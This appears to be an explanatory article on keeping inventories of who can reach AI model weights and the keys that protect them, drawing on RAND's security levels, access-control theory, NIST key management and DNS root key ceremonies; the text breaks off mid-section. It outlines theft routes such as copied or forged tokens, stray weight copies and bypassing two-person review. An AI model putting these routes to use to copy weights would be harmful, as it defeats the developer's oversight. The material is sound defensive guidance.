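# Access inventories for AI model weights and privileged keys

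## What is an access inventory, and why do model weights need one?

An access inventory is a maintained list of every credential, key and permission that lets a person or program reach a protected system. Each entry records the item's holder (who or what can use it), owner (who answers for it), purpose and expiry date. Any organisation with secrets needs such a list because it cannot revoke access it does not know about. For an AI developer, the most important entries are those that give access to its model weights.

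Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a huge set of these numbers plus the code that does arithmetic with them. Much of the vocabulary for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report starts from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that these models read and write). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides computing power, they need the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they might be able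 to infer from the weights.

Many of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, which can screen queries, limit how fast a customer sends them and suspend accounts that misuse the service. A copy running on someone else's machines bypasses these safeguards. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the copy, but whoever holds it can weaken them with further training. The loss is also permanent, because a company can't cancel a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

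The size of frontier models, the most capable available, helps defenders somewhat, because moving terabytes of data is slow and fairly conspicuous. But a thief may not need to move that much. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to yield dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the amount worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the file on disk.

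### One employee opens one file

Suppose an engineer on an evaluation team wants to open a single weight file, a checkpoint that the training system saved near the end of training. Authentication establishes who the engineer is, and authorisation determines whether they may open the file. A credential, such as a password or a hardware security key, is used for authentication because it proves an identity. An access grant is a recorded permission used for authorisation, such as the line in the storage system's rules that lets the evaluation team read this checkpoint. A new colleague may have a working login but no grant for the weights. A grant may also stay in the rules long after the reason for it has gone.

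The engineer signs in with her password and her hardware key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge. The login service checks both and issues a token, a short digital statement of her identity that is valid for a set time. Other systems then rely on the token. If it is a bearer token, it works for anyone who has it, so a thief who copies it from her laptop needs neither the password nor the device.

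Her program sends the token to the storage system and requests the checkpoint. The storage system confirms that the token is genuine and current, then looks for a grant that covers her and finds one through her membership of the evaluation team. The file it returns is still encrypted, and the decryption key is in a separate key management system with its own permission check. If she passes that check too, her program loads the weights, and the systems log which account reached which file and when. Designs differ in detail, but this is broadly the order of events.

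So one morning's work depends on an account, a password, a hardware key, a token, a team membership, and permissions to read the file and to use the key. An inventory that covers only some of these will be wrong about who can reach the weights. It will also miss people who never open the file but can reach it indirectly, for instance by changing the code that loads it.

### List, reconcile, revoke, audit

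Keeping this access under control takes four tasks, and the same engineer can show how each one fails.

The organisation has to list what exists. Suppose the engineer copies the checkpoint to a second server for a week's work and then forgets about it. The rules on the original now protect very little, because anyone who can reach the second server can get the same weights. RAND gives leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies as examples of files that may survive without anyone knowing. At Uber, attackers similarly exploited backups of user databases in a less secure environment that the company did not use for its live service.

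It also has to reconcile the list with the approval record, an independent record of who should have access, which draws on personnel files, clearances and approved requests. In March the engineer moves to a team that doesn't need the weights, but nobody removes her from the evaluation group. In June every technical check still passes, because her login is genuine, the grant exists and the log entry looks routine. The systems are correctly enforcing rules that are out of date. Nothing inside the access system will reveal this, so the list has to be compared with a record that someone else keeps.

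Revocation means making a credential or grant stop working before it would have expired. Here the company spots the mistake and disables her account, which stops her from logging in again. But the token she obtained an hour earlier may still work if the storage system accepts any genuine, unexpired token without checking with the login service again. A separate key that she once created for an automated script may also still work. If so, it becomes an orphaned credential, which is one that works but has no current, authorised holder or owner.

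An organisation can wrongly believe that it has done all of this, so somebody has to audit the result by trying the old credential, searching for stray copies and comparing the logs with the list. RAND treats a security policy that is written down but not implemented as a distinct route for attackers. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys, through an access token for its Azure cloud service that granted more access than the company intended. Testing what the token opened should have caught the error.

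### RAND's attack vectors

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. It drew on published incidents and interviews with 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Most of the 38 have a documented history in ordinary computer systems. There is less evidence for vectors specific to AI, and the experts largely agreed that nobody knew how well those would work.

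Three of the categories bear most directly on an access inventory, and they hold 11 of the 38 vectors between them.

One category covers the theft or misuse of existing credentials: tricking people into giving them up, guessing passwords, finding credentials left exposed, and using limited access to gain more. Such cases are often mundane. In 2012, attackers got Dropbox user credentials with a password that an employee had reused and that had leaked in another company's breach. RAND singles out "break glass" access, the emergency access that a few people in operations or legal departments may hold, sometimes to every relevant encryption key. This access bypasses many of the other defences, and some of the departments that hold it are not especially technical.

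Another category of attack targets the access control system itself. An attacker who takes over the service that issues credentials can create new ones that look valid to every system that trusts the service. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service, and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. An inventory of users would not have shown the forged tokens, but one that includes privileged keys, whose holders can decrypt weights, issue credentials or change access rules, at least shows where such an attack would start.

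The last of the three covers ways around the main security system: faulty configuration, neglected alternative logins, and unmonitored extra copies like the one on the engineer's forgotten server. The remaining six categories include unauthorised code, physical break-ins and bribery. An inventory helps less with these, although a company can use it to identify which employees attackers would have reason to bribe.

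The experts disagreed relatively little about the feasibility of attacks in these three categories, and much more about espionage, physical intrusion and compromised suppliers. The case for controlling credentials and copies is therefore one of the firmer parts of the report. It still rests on analogy, because the examples mostly involve user data and corporate networks rather than model weights.

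### Five security levels

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described the protection a developer would need against each class. These levels of protection are called SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the access measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access rules for sensitive assets; multifactor login; a log of which account reached the weights and when |
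| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Hardware security keys; encryption keys in a key management system; tracking of permissions and frequent removal of unneeded ones; control of stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations; caps on the number of people with access; two-person approval of changes to sensitive code; periodic renewal of permissions |
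| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Isolated storage; logs that hardware protects from editing; further approval before any one or two people can physically reach the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone; no recovery route for lost keys |

The basic inventory appears at SL2, where RAND expects the security team to keep a current record of what each person, device, role and piece of software can access. RAND does not claim that SL2 stops insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer could have an accurate inventory and still be vulnerable to the people listed in it.

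Under SL3, the engineer in the example could no longer read the file. She would work through an interface that lets her run the model, or run her own code on it, but makes the weights hard to copy out. The benchmark limits this output-restricted access to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the power to make copies to 20.

These levels are based on expert judgement, not trials of defended systems, and RAND presents them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed on details of SL3, and disagreed in principle about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

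### Fewer copies and fewer people

Two of the eight urgent priorities in the report's summary are directly relevant to the inventory. RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems, and to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. It thought most of the eight priorities were feasible within about a year, and judged in 2024 that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented them.

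Both pieces of advice shorten the list, which makes it easier to get right. Ten storage locations and 200 authorised people give up to 2,000 combinations of person and place to check, while three locations and 50 people give up to 150. Centralising also has to come early, because a company cannot log or restrict access to a copy it has lost track of.

The number of holders also matters because the protection from a per-account output limit depends on an accurate count of the accounts. In RAND's example of a restricted interface, each approved researcher might take out 1 gigabyte of results a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. Fifty accounts working together, or one attacker controlling all fifty, could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, and a compressed copy would take less time. (The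 same passage suggests capping total output at under 1 per cent of the weights a year, but a single researcher's quota would already exceed that for a model of this size.)

Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Their objection has some force, since researchers need to work with the models, and popular software for debugging them and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict, because they let many people use the weights while few can copy them. That seems right for routine use, but less so for research that needs to look inside the model.

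### What has followed since 2024

RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It renames the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight") to keep the two scales apart. The new levels add to the old ones, because a company that wants to protect its insights must first protect the underlying models to an appropriate level. It can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

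The comparison also shows why weights suit an inventory better than most secrets do. A company can put weights on a few servers and list every way to reach them. Insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it.

Other groups are working towards Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the original scale, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the scale's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and national security leaders, are working on a technical roadmap and a standard. In May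 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It credits the term SL5 to RAND but is not a RAND publication.

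## What must be listed before an inventory is complete?

RAND's SL2 benchmark includes keeping a record of access and removing permissions that nobody needs anymore. A two-column list of names and files is enough for the record, but removing unneeded permissions also requires knowing why each one exists, whether anyone still uses it, and what someone would have to switch off to end it.

### The fields of a record

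RAND doesn't prescribe a format for the list. Ten fields are probably enough to support listing, reconciliation, revocation and audit. For the evaluation engineer and her checkpoint, they might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Final checkpoint of model A, evaluation store | Nobody can answer "who can open this?" |
| Credential | Hardware key 4417, used with membership of the evaluation group | The company disables one way in and overlooks another |
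| Holder | The engineer, by staff number | A log entry leads to an account but not to a person |
| Owner | Head of evaluation | Nobody has to answer for the entry, so it stays |
| Approver | Head of model security | An engineer could give herself access and nobody would notice |
| Purpose | Pre-release testing of model A | A reviewer can't tell when the need has ended |
| Issue date | 12 January | After a theft, investigators can't tell whether the access existed at the time |
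| Expiry | 12 April | Access continues until somebody remembers to remove it |
| Last use | 3 March | Forgotten access looks the same as access in daily use |
| Means of revocation | Remove from group, end open sessions, disable key | Staff work out the steps in an emergency and miss some |

An expiry date of 12 April would have ended this engineer's access even though nobody noticed that she had changed teams. At SL3, RAND allows no permanent access. An expiry date also makes mistakes easier to spot, because an engineer whose access ends too early complains the same day, while nobody has a reason to complain about access that never ends.

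The holder, owner and approver should usually be different people. If an engineer creates a key for an automated script and the record names her in all three roles, it lists nobody else to ask whether the script is still needed after she leaves. Leaving the key active then looks like the safe choice. The holder field is also accurate only if each person has their own account, which RAND requires even at SL1. If five colleagues share a login, the inventory lists them as one holder.

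The last-use field needs more care than the others. Emergency ("break glass") access may go unused for years and still be necessary, so a long period without use is a reason to ask the owner about the entry rather than delete it. Recent use doesn't prove legitimate use, because a thief with a copied token would appear in the log as the token's holder.

Linked tables of people, credentials, resources and grants are easier to maintain than a single spreadsheet, because one hardware key may open forty systems and several credentials may open one checkpoint. The tables should contain an identifier for each secret but never the secret itself, or anyone who read the inventory could use everything on it. Even without the secrets, the inventory would help an attacker choose whom to bribe or hack, so it should itself be listed as a sensitive resource.

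### Lampson's access matrix

The standard abstract description of such permissions comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. He imagined a table with a row for every "domain", meaning anything with its own set of powers, such as a user or a running program. Each column is an object that needs protection. The cell where row *d* meets column *x* contains the set of things that *d* may do to *x*, such as read or write. A small matrix for a weight store might look like this:

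| | Checkpoint | Deployment script | Access policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | read | | |
| Deployment service | read | run | |
| Pipeline administrator | | read, write | |
| Security lead | | | read, write |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty. The matrix for a company with 5,000 accounts and a million files would have 5 billion cells, so a working system stores the contents more compactly. Lampson described two main options.

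A system can store the matrix by column, keeping with each object an access control list of who may do what to it. This makes it easy to find who can open a particular checkpoint, at least for the names on the list, but harder to find everything a particular engineer can open, since someone has to search the list on every object.

Alternatively, a system can store the matrix by row and give each domain its own set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable item that identifies an object and what its holder may do with it. This makes it easy to see what the engineer can open but hard to see who can open the checkpoint, just as examining a door's lock won't reveal how many keys exist.

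Bearer tokens resemble capabilities, but they are harder to control. In Lampson's design, the operating system keeps capabilities in protected memory, where a program can't alter or invent them. A token on a laptop has no such protection. The storage service may accept a valid token without having a list of the others in circulation. The login service can count tokens reliably when it issues them, so it has to log each one with its recipient, scope, issue time and expiry. RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for a log of sensitive interactions that accepts new entries but no edits, and token issuance belongs in it. The log will still miss copied and forged tokens, which is one reason signing keys need stricter accounting of their own.

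Lampson also considered one big table of triples, each giving a domain, an object and the rights that connect them. He thought this usually impractical for a running system because the memory-protection hardware of the time wouldn't use the table, it might not fit in fast memory, and a public file would need an entry for every domain. These objections matter much less for a list that a security team consults a few times a day. An access inventory is roughly this table, compiled outside the running system from access lists and issuance logs. It goes out of date, so each entry also needs the time the team last collected it.

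### Twelve names, twenty-one people

Anyone who reads only the checkpoint column of the small matrix will miss two people who can get access to the checkpoint. The pipeline administrator has no rights over it, but she can rewrite the deployment script, which is run by a service that can read the checkpoint. The security lead can't read it today either, but he can edit the policy and add himself.

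The inventory has to record who can create access as well as who has it now. Under Lampson's rules for changing the matrix, a domain with the "owner" right over an object can give any domain any right over that object. (This right is a technical power to grant access, whereas the inventory's owner is the person answerable for an entry.) A right can also have a "copy flag", which lets whoever has the right pass it on. RAND's similarly broad definition of a sensitive interaction covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security.

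Some access is temporary. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an "indirect" read, in which one process borrows another's right to read a file. The borrower loses the right after using it, so the access matrix, which records who holds which rights, ends up unchanged. A common equivalent in cloud services is the assumable role, a bundle of permissions that a person takes up for perhaps an hour. A nightly snapshot of who is using the role will usually be empty, so the inventory must list everyone who can assume it.

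Suppose a company wants to know how many people can reach one weight store. Its access list names 12 people individually. The list also includes a group that contains another group of 9 people, 4 of whom are among the 12. Three pipeline administrators, none of them counted yet, can change the code that loads the weights. Two backup operators, one of whom is already on the list, can restore a readable copy.

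| Route | People | Already counted | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named on the weight store | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Nested group | 9 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Pipeline administrators | 3 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Backup operators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

The total is 21. Reading only the names gives 12 and misses nine people, while adding up the four routes gives 26 and counts five people twice. The company has to match accounts to people to get the right total, because an administrator often has one account for ordinary work and another for privileged work. The total would be higher if anyone outside the 21 could edit the policy or assume a role with access.

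RAND points out that direct read access makes copying trivial, so the difference could decide whether the company meets SL3's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. If all 21 people can read the file directly, the company would exceed the limit even though the number of names on its list falls within it.

The 21 are not equally dangerous. Under SL3's two-person rule for sensitive code, a pipeline administrator would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The rule only helps if it can't be bypassed, and RAND mentions two ways to bypass it, which are features that force a change through and direct edits to the underlying files. A backup operator who can restore only an encrypted file, and can't get the key, shouldn't be counted. Each person's route is worth recording next to their name, along with whatever else they would need to use it.

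### Can a program find every route?

Nobody can trace such routes by hand through thousands of accounts. A program can do it for some narrower versions of the problem, but no program can solve the most general version.

Harrison and colleagues combined an access matrix with a finite set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy rows or columns. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't have it. A starting matrix is "safe" for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak.

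Leaks in this sense aren't necessarily bad, because all deliberate sharing involves them. The paper therefore suggests removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. To check whether it is safe to give a contractor some right, a company should take out the administrators who could pass that right on but whom it trusts not to, and see whether the right can still spread. The test's reliability depends on the company's judgement about whom to trust.

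Their main result is that no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system and every starting matrix. The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

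Harrison and colleagues then built a protection system that imitates any Turing machine. Each visited tape cell becomes a subject in the matrix, and ownership rights link each subject to the next to keep the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's current state. Each command performs one move of the machine and creates a new subject when the head moves onto fresh tape. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. So an algorithm that could always predict leaks could also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

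This sounds worse for access inventories than it is. The theorem rules out one method that works for every system, and Harrison and colleagues say plainly that people can still settle restricted or individual cases. Safety becomes decidable if commands can't create anything new, although the general problem is then still likely to take exponential time. It is also decidable if each command performs only a single step, but the authors considered such systems unrealistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the analysis of how hard that single-step case is, and traced it to a faulty assumption.)

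A more useful special case soon appeared. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system, also in 1976, whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size. Lipton and Snyder followed in 1977 with *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. This line of work became known as the take-grant model, which avoids the difficulty by fixing the rules in advance.

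Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the system as a graph. The points are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't, and arrows between them carry labels such as read, write, take and grant. Four rules change who has which rights:

- If *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has.
- If *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
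- A subject can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights over something.

Suppose a contractor has the take right over the deployment service, perhaps because he can read the file that stores its credentials. The service has the read right over the checkpoint. One use of the take rule gives the contractor that right too.

The general test looks for a longer chain of the same sort. Somebody must already have the right, and a suitable path of take and grant arrows must connect that holder to the person in question. Bishop calls a cluster of subjects joined by such arrows an island. If the members of an island cooperate, any of them can obtain whatever rights another member has. Certain paths through objects act as bridges to other islands. Doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work of finding these connections, even though the create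 rule allows an unlimited number of new points.

Bishop also sets out a stricter test for theft, which asks whether someone can obtain a right even if nobody who had it at the start grants it to anyone else. The contractor meets this test too, because the deployment service never granted him anything. The sharing test suits cases where attackers control several accounts or several employees collude. The theft test is closer to the case of one dishonest person among colleagues who guard their own access.

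Information can also move without any transfer of rights. If an engineer can read the checkpoint and write to a shared folder, she can put a copy there, and everyone who can read the folder can get the weights without any right over the original. Bishop has a separate set of rules for these flows, which matter here because a thief only needs a copy of the weights.

The model is fast partly because it is simple. For example, its rules have no exception for a take that needs a second person's approval, so it would overstate what a pipeline administrator can do alone. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, proposed three extensions, used the extended model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system, and worked out how to fix them. It concluded that the model can find flaws in real systems with the proper extensions.

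Automated analysers of cloud policies can answer an even narrower question. They can treat the current policies as fixed and search for any request that the policies would allow but the company would not want, such as a read of the weight store by an unapproved account. They don't have to consider every future sequence of commands, so the undecidability result doesn't apply. But if an analyser finds no such request, that finding covers only what the policies contain, and only until someone edits them. The pipeline administrator who alters the loading code, for example, may not appear in the weight store's policy. It would be sensible to use a policy analyser for direct permissions and a graph for routes through people and software, and to rerun both after every significant change.

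### Finding every copy of the weights

All these methods start from a resource the company already knows about, so the company also needs a list of every copy of the weights.

RAND's AI security tool, a catalogue of protective measures for AI systems, includes a control (MW.ISM-2) under which developers maintain a central inventory of production machine-learning models, with governance and access control. The tool links this control to model theft, attacks through suppliers and "improper inventory management", a recognised weakness of programming interfaces.

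The control covers only "production" models, meaning those in service. That is too narrow for this purpose, because the final checkpoint on a research cluster is just as useful to a thief. RAND's 2024 report is a better starting point. It lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service through a programming interface, and installations run by another organisation. A company can go through them one at a time and identify the copies each one produces.

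Training often produces many checkpoints, and the late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Each needs an entry that gives its training run, location and deletion date. Research produces fine-tuned variants, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. A variant can be more dangerous than the original if the extra training removed its refusals. Its entry should name the parent model, so that any restriction on the parent also applies to its descendants. Public services can create variants too, because RAND counts fine-tuning by customers as part of the public service environment.

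Inference servers, the machines that run a model for its users, are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of them as storage. Each must load some or all of the weights into memory, where the machine's administrators may be able to read them. The number of servers can change hourly with demand, so it is more practical to list each cluster, the service identity that loads the weights, and the people who administer both than to keep an entry for every machine.

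Backups put two of the tool's controls in tension. Control MW.BR-1 tells developers to back up model weights regularly and store the backups in secure locations, which RAND says is partly to prevent theft. It's hard to see how a backup prevents theft, because although it protects against loss, it adds another place to steal from and may survive long after someone deletes the original. Every backup should therefore go into the inventory when the system makes it, with its own expiry date and list of people who can restore it.

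Weights in a partner's cloud are harder still to inventory, because the partner controls the accounts. The developer may know that a copy exists but not who administers the machines. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the developer's own. To check this, the developer would need the partner to supply its list of access holders and keep it current, presumably as a condition of the contract.

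A company probably needs two ways to keep its list of copies complete. The first is to control how copies are made. At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy and fix the number of copies in advance. The system records the copying, and the approvals form a list of the copies that should exist.

The other is to search for copies that nobody approved. RAND's SL2 benchmark accepts regular searches of the internal network as an alternative to blocking improper copies. The AI security tool recommends using hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to detect tampering with weights. Hashes can also be used to find exact duplicates, but not copies that someone has compressed, encrypted, split up or trained further, because each change produces a different hash. So a search also has to look for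 very large files, unexpected storage bills and heavy transfers between machines. It may still miss some copies, so a separate check has to estimate how many.

Some entries may need to be secret even from the people who maintain the rest. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Most employees shouldn't know where these decoys are, but whoever searches for stray copies needs a way to recognise a decoy, or they will report or delete it. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective, so they may not be worth much effort.

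Each copy on the list needs its own count of the people who can reach it. If 21 people can reach the weight store, and a partner's cloud that holds another copy has ten administrators who don't work for the developer, then 31 people can reach the model.

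## How are cryptographic keys and their custodians accounted for?

A backup operator's access to the weights may depend on whether she can get the decryption key. Encryption leaves a developer much less to guard, since a typical key is only 32 bytes long, but the developer still has to know who has it. It therefore also needs a list of its keys, the devices and backups that store them, and the people who look after them.

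### From the master key to the weights

A good place for an important key is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. HSMs are too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights, so storage systems commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with a master key inside the HSM.

When a company stores a checkpoint, a program generates a random data key and encrypts the file with it. The HSM wraps the data key, and the storage system keeps the wrapped key beside the encrypted checkpoint. The program then erases the unwrapped copy. To load the model, an inference server sends the wrapped key to the HSM. The HSM, or a service in front of it, checks the server's permission, unwraps the key and returns it over an encrypted connection. The server then decrypts the weights into its memory.

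The master key never leaves the HSM in readable form, but the data key does whenever a server loads the model, and an administrator of that server may be able to copy it. A thief doesn't need the master key either if he controls an account that can ask the HSM to unwrap things. The key inventory therefore has to cover more than master keys:

| Item | What to record about it |
|---|---|
| Data key | The copies of the weights it encrypts, and the machines that receive it in readable form |
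| Wrapped data key | Every place that stores it, including backups |
| Master key | The data keys it wraps, the HSMs that hold it, and the accounts that can ask for unwrapping |
| HSM | Serial number, location and administrators, including those of spare and retired devices |
| Backup of the master key | Location, form, and what someone would need to restore it |
| Activation card, PIN or key share | Custodian, container and seal number |
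| Custodian | Name, date of appointment and deputy |

In a key inventory, the dependencies between keys matter as much as the entries for individual keys. If one master key encrypts the data keys for 40 checkpoints, losing it puts all 40 at risk, and the company can only work that out quickly if it has recorded those dependencies.

Signing keys also belong on the list, even though they don't encrypt anything. An intruder with the login service's token-signing key could forge a token that identifies them as the inference server and use it to request that the HSM unwrap the data key, which a correctly working HSM would do.

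### What NIST asks organisations to record

The standard civilian guidance in the United States is *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57), published by NIST, the government's standards institute. Part 1, whose current fifth revision dates from May 2020, requires organisations to inventory all long-term keys. Each entry should show who or what owns or shares the key, its type, algorithm and length, what it is for, and when it expires. As with other secrets, the key itself must be left out unless the inventory also serves as the key backup.

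Certificates, which tie a public key to a named owner, must be added to the inventory as soon as they are created. NIST explains that many organisations installed certificates without recording the details, then suffered outages when one expired or had to be replaced in a hurry.

When a key's owner leaves, NIST wants the organisation to tell everyone else who uses that key to stop. For a key pair with a certificate, this usually means publishing a revocation list. For a symmetric key, where the same secret both encrypts and decrypts, the organisation uses its inventory to find the other holders and contacts them. This works well for communications, because a key is useless for impersonating someone once nobody accepts it. It works much less well for stored weights, because a former employee who has both the data key and an encrypted copy of the file can decrypt it without anyone's cooperation.

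A list of owners also leaves out people who handled a key without owning it. According to the guidance, humans should preferably be unable to view keys, and any access to a readable key must be traceable to the person, device or program responsible. The guidance suggests that a sophisticated system could identify everything that had control of a key from creation to destruction. Investigators can use such a record to narrow down when a theft happened and who could have been involved. Some details are worth keeping after a key is destroyed, because a copy may turn up later and someone will have to work out what it protected.

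An organisation that loses its only master key loses everything encrypted under it, so NIST advises keeping backups of master keys for as long as anyone needs the data. But each extra copy, like each backup of the weights, is another one that could be stolen, and it may add another custodian who could be corrupted. A company can usually replace a lost signing key, and NIST discourages backing up signing keys in most cases and forbids archiving them.

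Barker and Barker (2025) published a draft of the sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* in December 2025, and NIST's *Key Management* page still listed it as a draft in a table that runs to April 2026. The draft keeps the inventory rules almost unchanged, except that the inventory must describe "each long-term key" where the 2020 text has "each key". This excludes keys that exist for a single session, but a data key that protects a checkpoint for months would still qualify.

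### Signed receipts and physical counts

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies and not binding on systems that handle US national security information. Keys for those systems come under communications security (COMSEC), an older discipline in which military units account for keys much as they account for ammunition.

Each key has a named person responsible for it. In STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a checklist for inspecting US defence sites, the inspector looks for a current letter appointing the custodian. A site that borrows its keys from another account instead needs a "hand receipt holder", someone who has signed for them.

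The custodian formally acknowledges each delivery and reports each transfer, so an item that leaves one account should appear in another. Staff who use the keys count them at every change of shift, every day, or whenever they lock the container, depending on the material. The US Navy also counted all keys every six months and equipment every year, and did a special count whenever the custodian or the commander changed.

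An older U.S. Army pamphlet told units to destroy superseded keys immediately, in front of a witness, and record the destruction. Commanders could allow a delay of up to 72 hours only if destruction equipment was unavailable outside working hours. A missing item, a broken seal or an unrecorded destruction calls for an incident report, so that whoever controls the key can decide whether every user must switch to a new one. Outside auditors also count everything charged to an account, including items out on loan, and, according to the Army training text *Comsec Account Audits*, may arrive unannounced.

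The U.S. Air Force (1997) applied two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. This means storing them so that no one, including the custodian, can access them alone.

Several of these documents are decades old, though the 2026 checklist shows that at least the written appointment is still required. A company can't copy everything in the system. For example, the U.S. Navy's key-accounting manual, *EKMS-1E* (2017), warns that people who break the rules could face prosecution under the espionage laws, and no employer can threaten that on its own authority. But a developer could easily adopt the joint count, in which the outgoing and incoming custodians check every item together before the outgoing custodian leaves.

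A physical count of keys can match the records exactly even if someone has secretly made any number of copies, because copying a digital key leaves the original in place. HSMs and smartcards make keys hard to copy, so counting the devices comes close to counting the keys.

### The DNS root key

Most organisations keep their key custody private, but anyone can watch how the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) is used. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from a single key, the root key signing key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year, each time using the key to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

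The two sites are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, according to slides by Filip. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), the HSMs won't operate without smartcards, which are kept in tamper-evident bags inside safe deposit boxes. Opening a box takes two metal keys, one kept by IANA and the other by a crypto officer, a volunteer from outside the organisation. Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three are enough.

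IANA also limits its own staff's access. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), the administrator who runs a ceremony may pass the outer three security tiers alone but needs a witness to enter the ceremony room or the safe room. Other employees hold the combinations to the safes. A volunteer's account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) describes checking the bags, seals and serial numbers during the ceremony, which is essentially a COMSEC inventory done in front of observers.

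The public schedule shows changes of custodian and equipment. IANA lists the replacement of one crypto officer at the eastern site in October 2024 and two at the western site in February 2025. The page *DNSSEC Information* lists the destruction of two hardware security modules as scheduled for August 2026 and links to independent audit reports on the controls.

A crypto officer who leaves takes away little more than a metal key. It can't open the box without IANA's key, and the box is in a safe, in a room she can't enter alone. IANA can also change the lock. Recovery, by contrast, depends on any five of the seven people who hold shares of certain master material, according to BTW Media.

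An AI developer couldn't run its daily operations this way. IANA needs its key four times a year, while a developer's HSM may have to unwrap data keys every time a server starts. A ceremony is better suited to creating the master key, backing it up and replacing its custodians, with automatic permission checks controlling routine use.

### Two of five custodians leave

A developer might back up its master key by splitting it into five shares, any three of which recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It works because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

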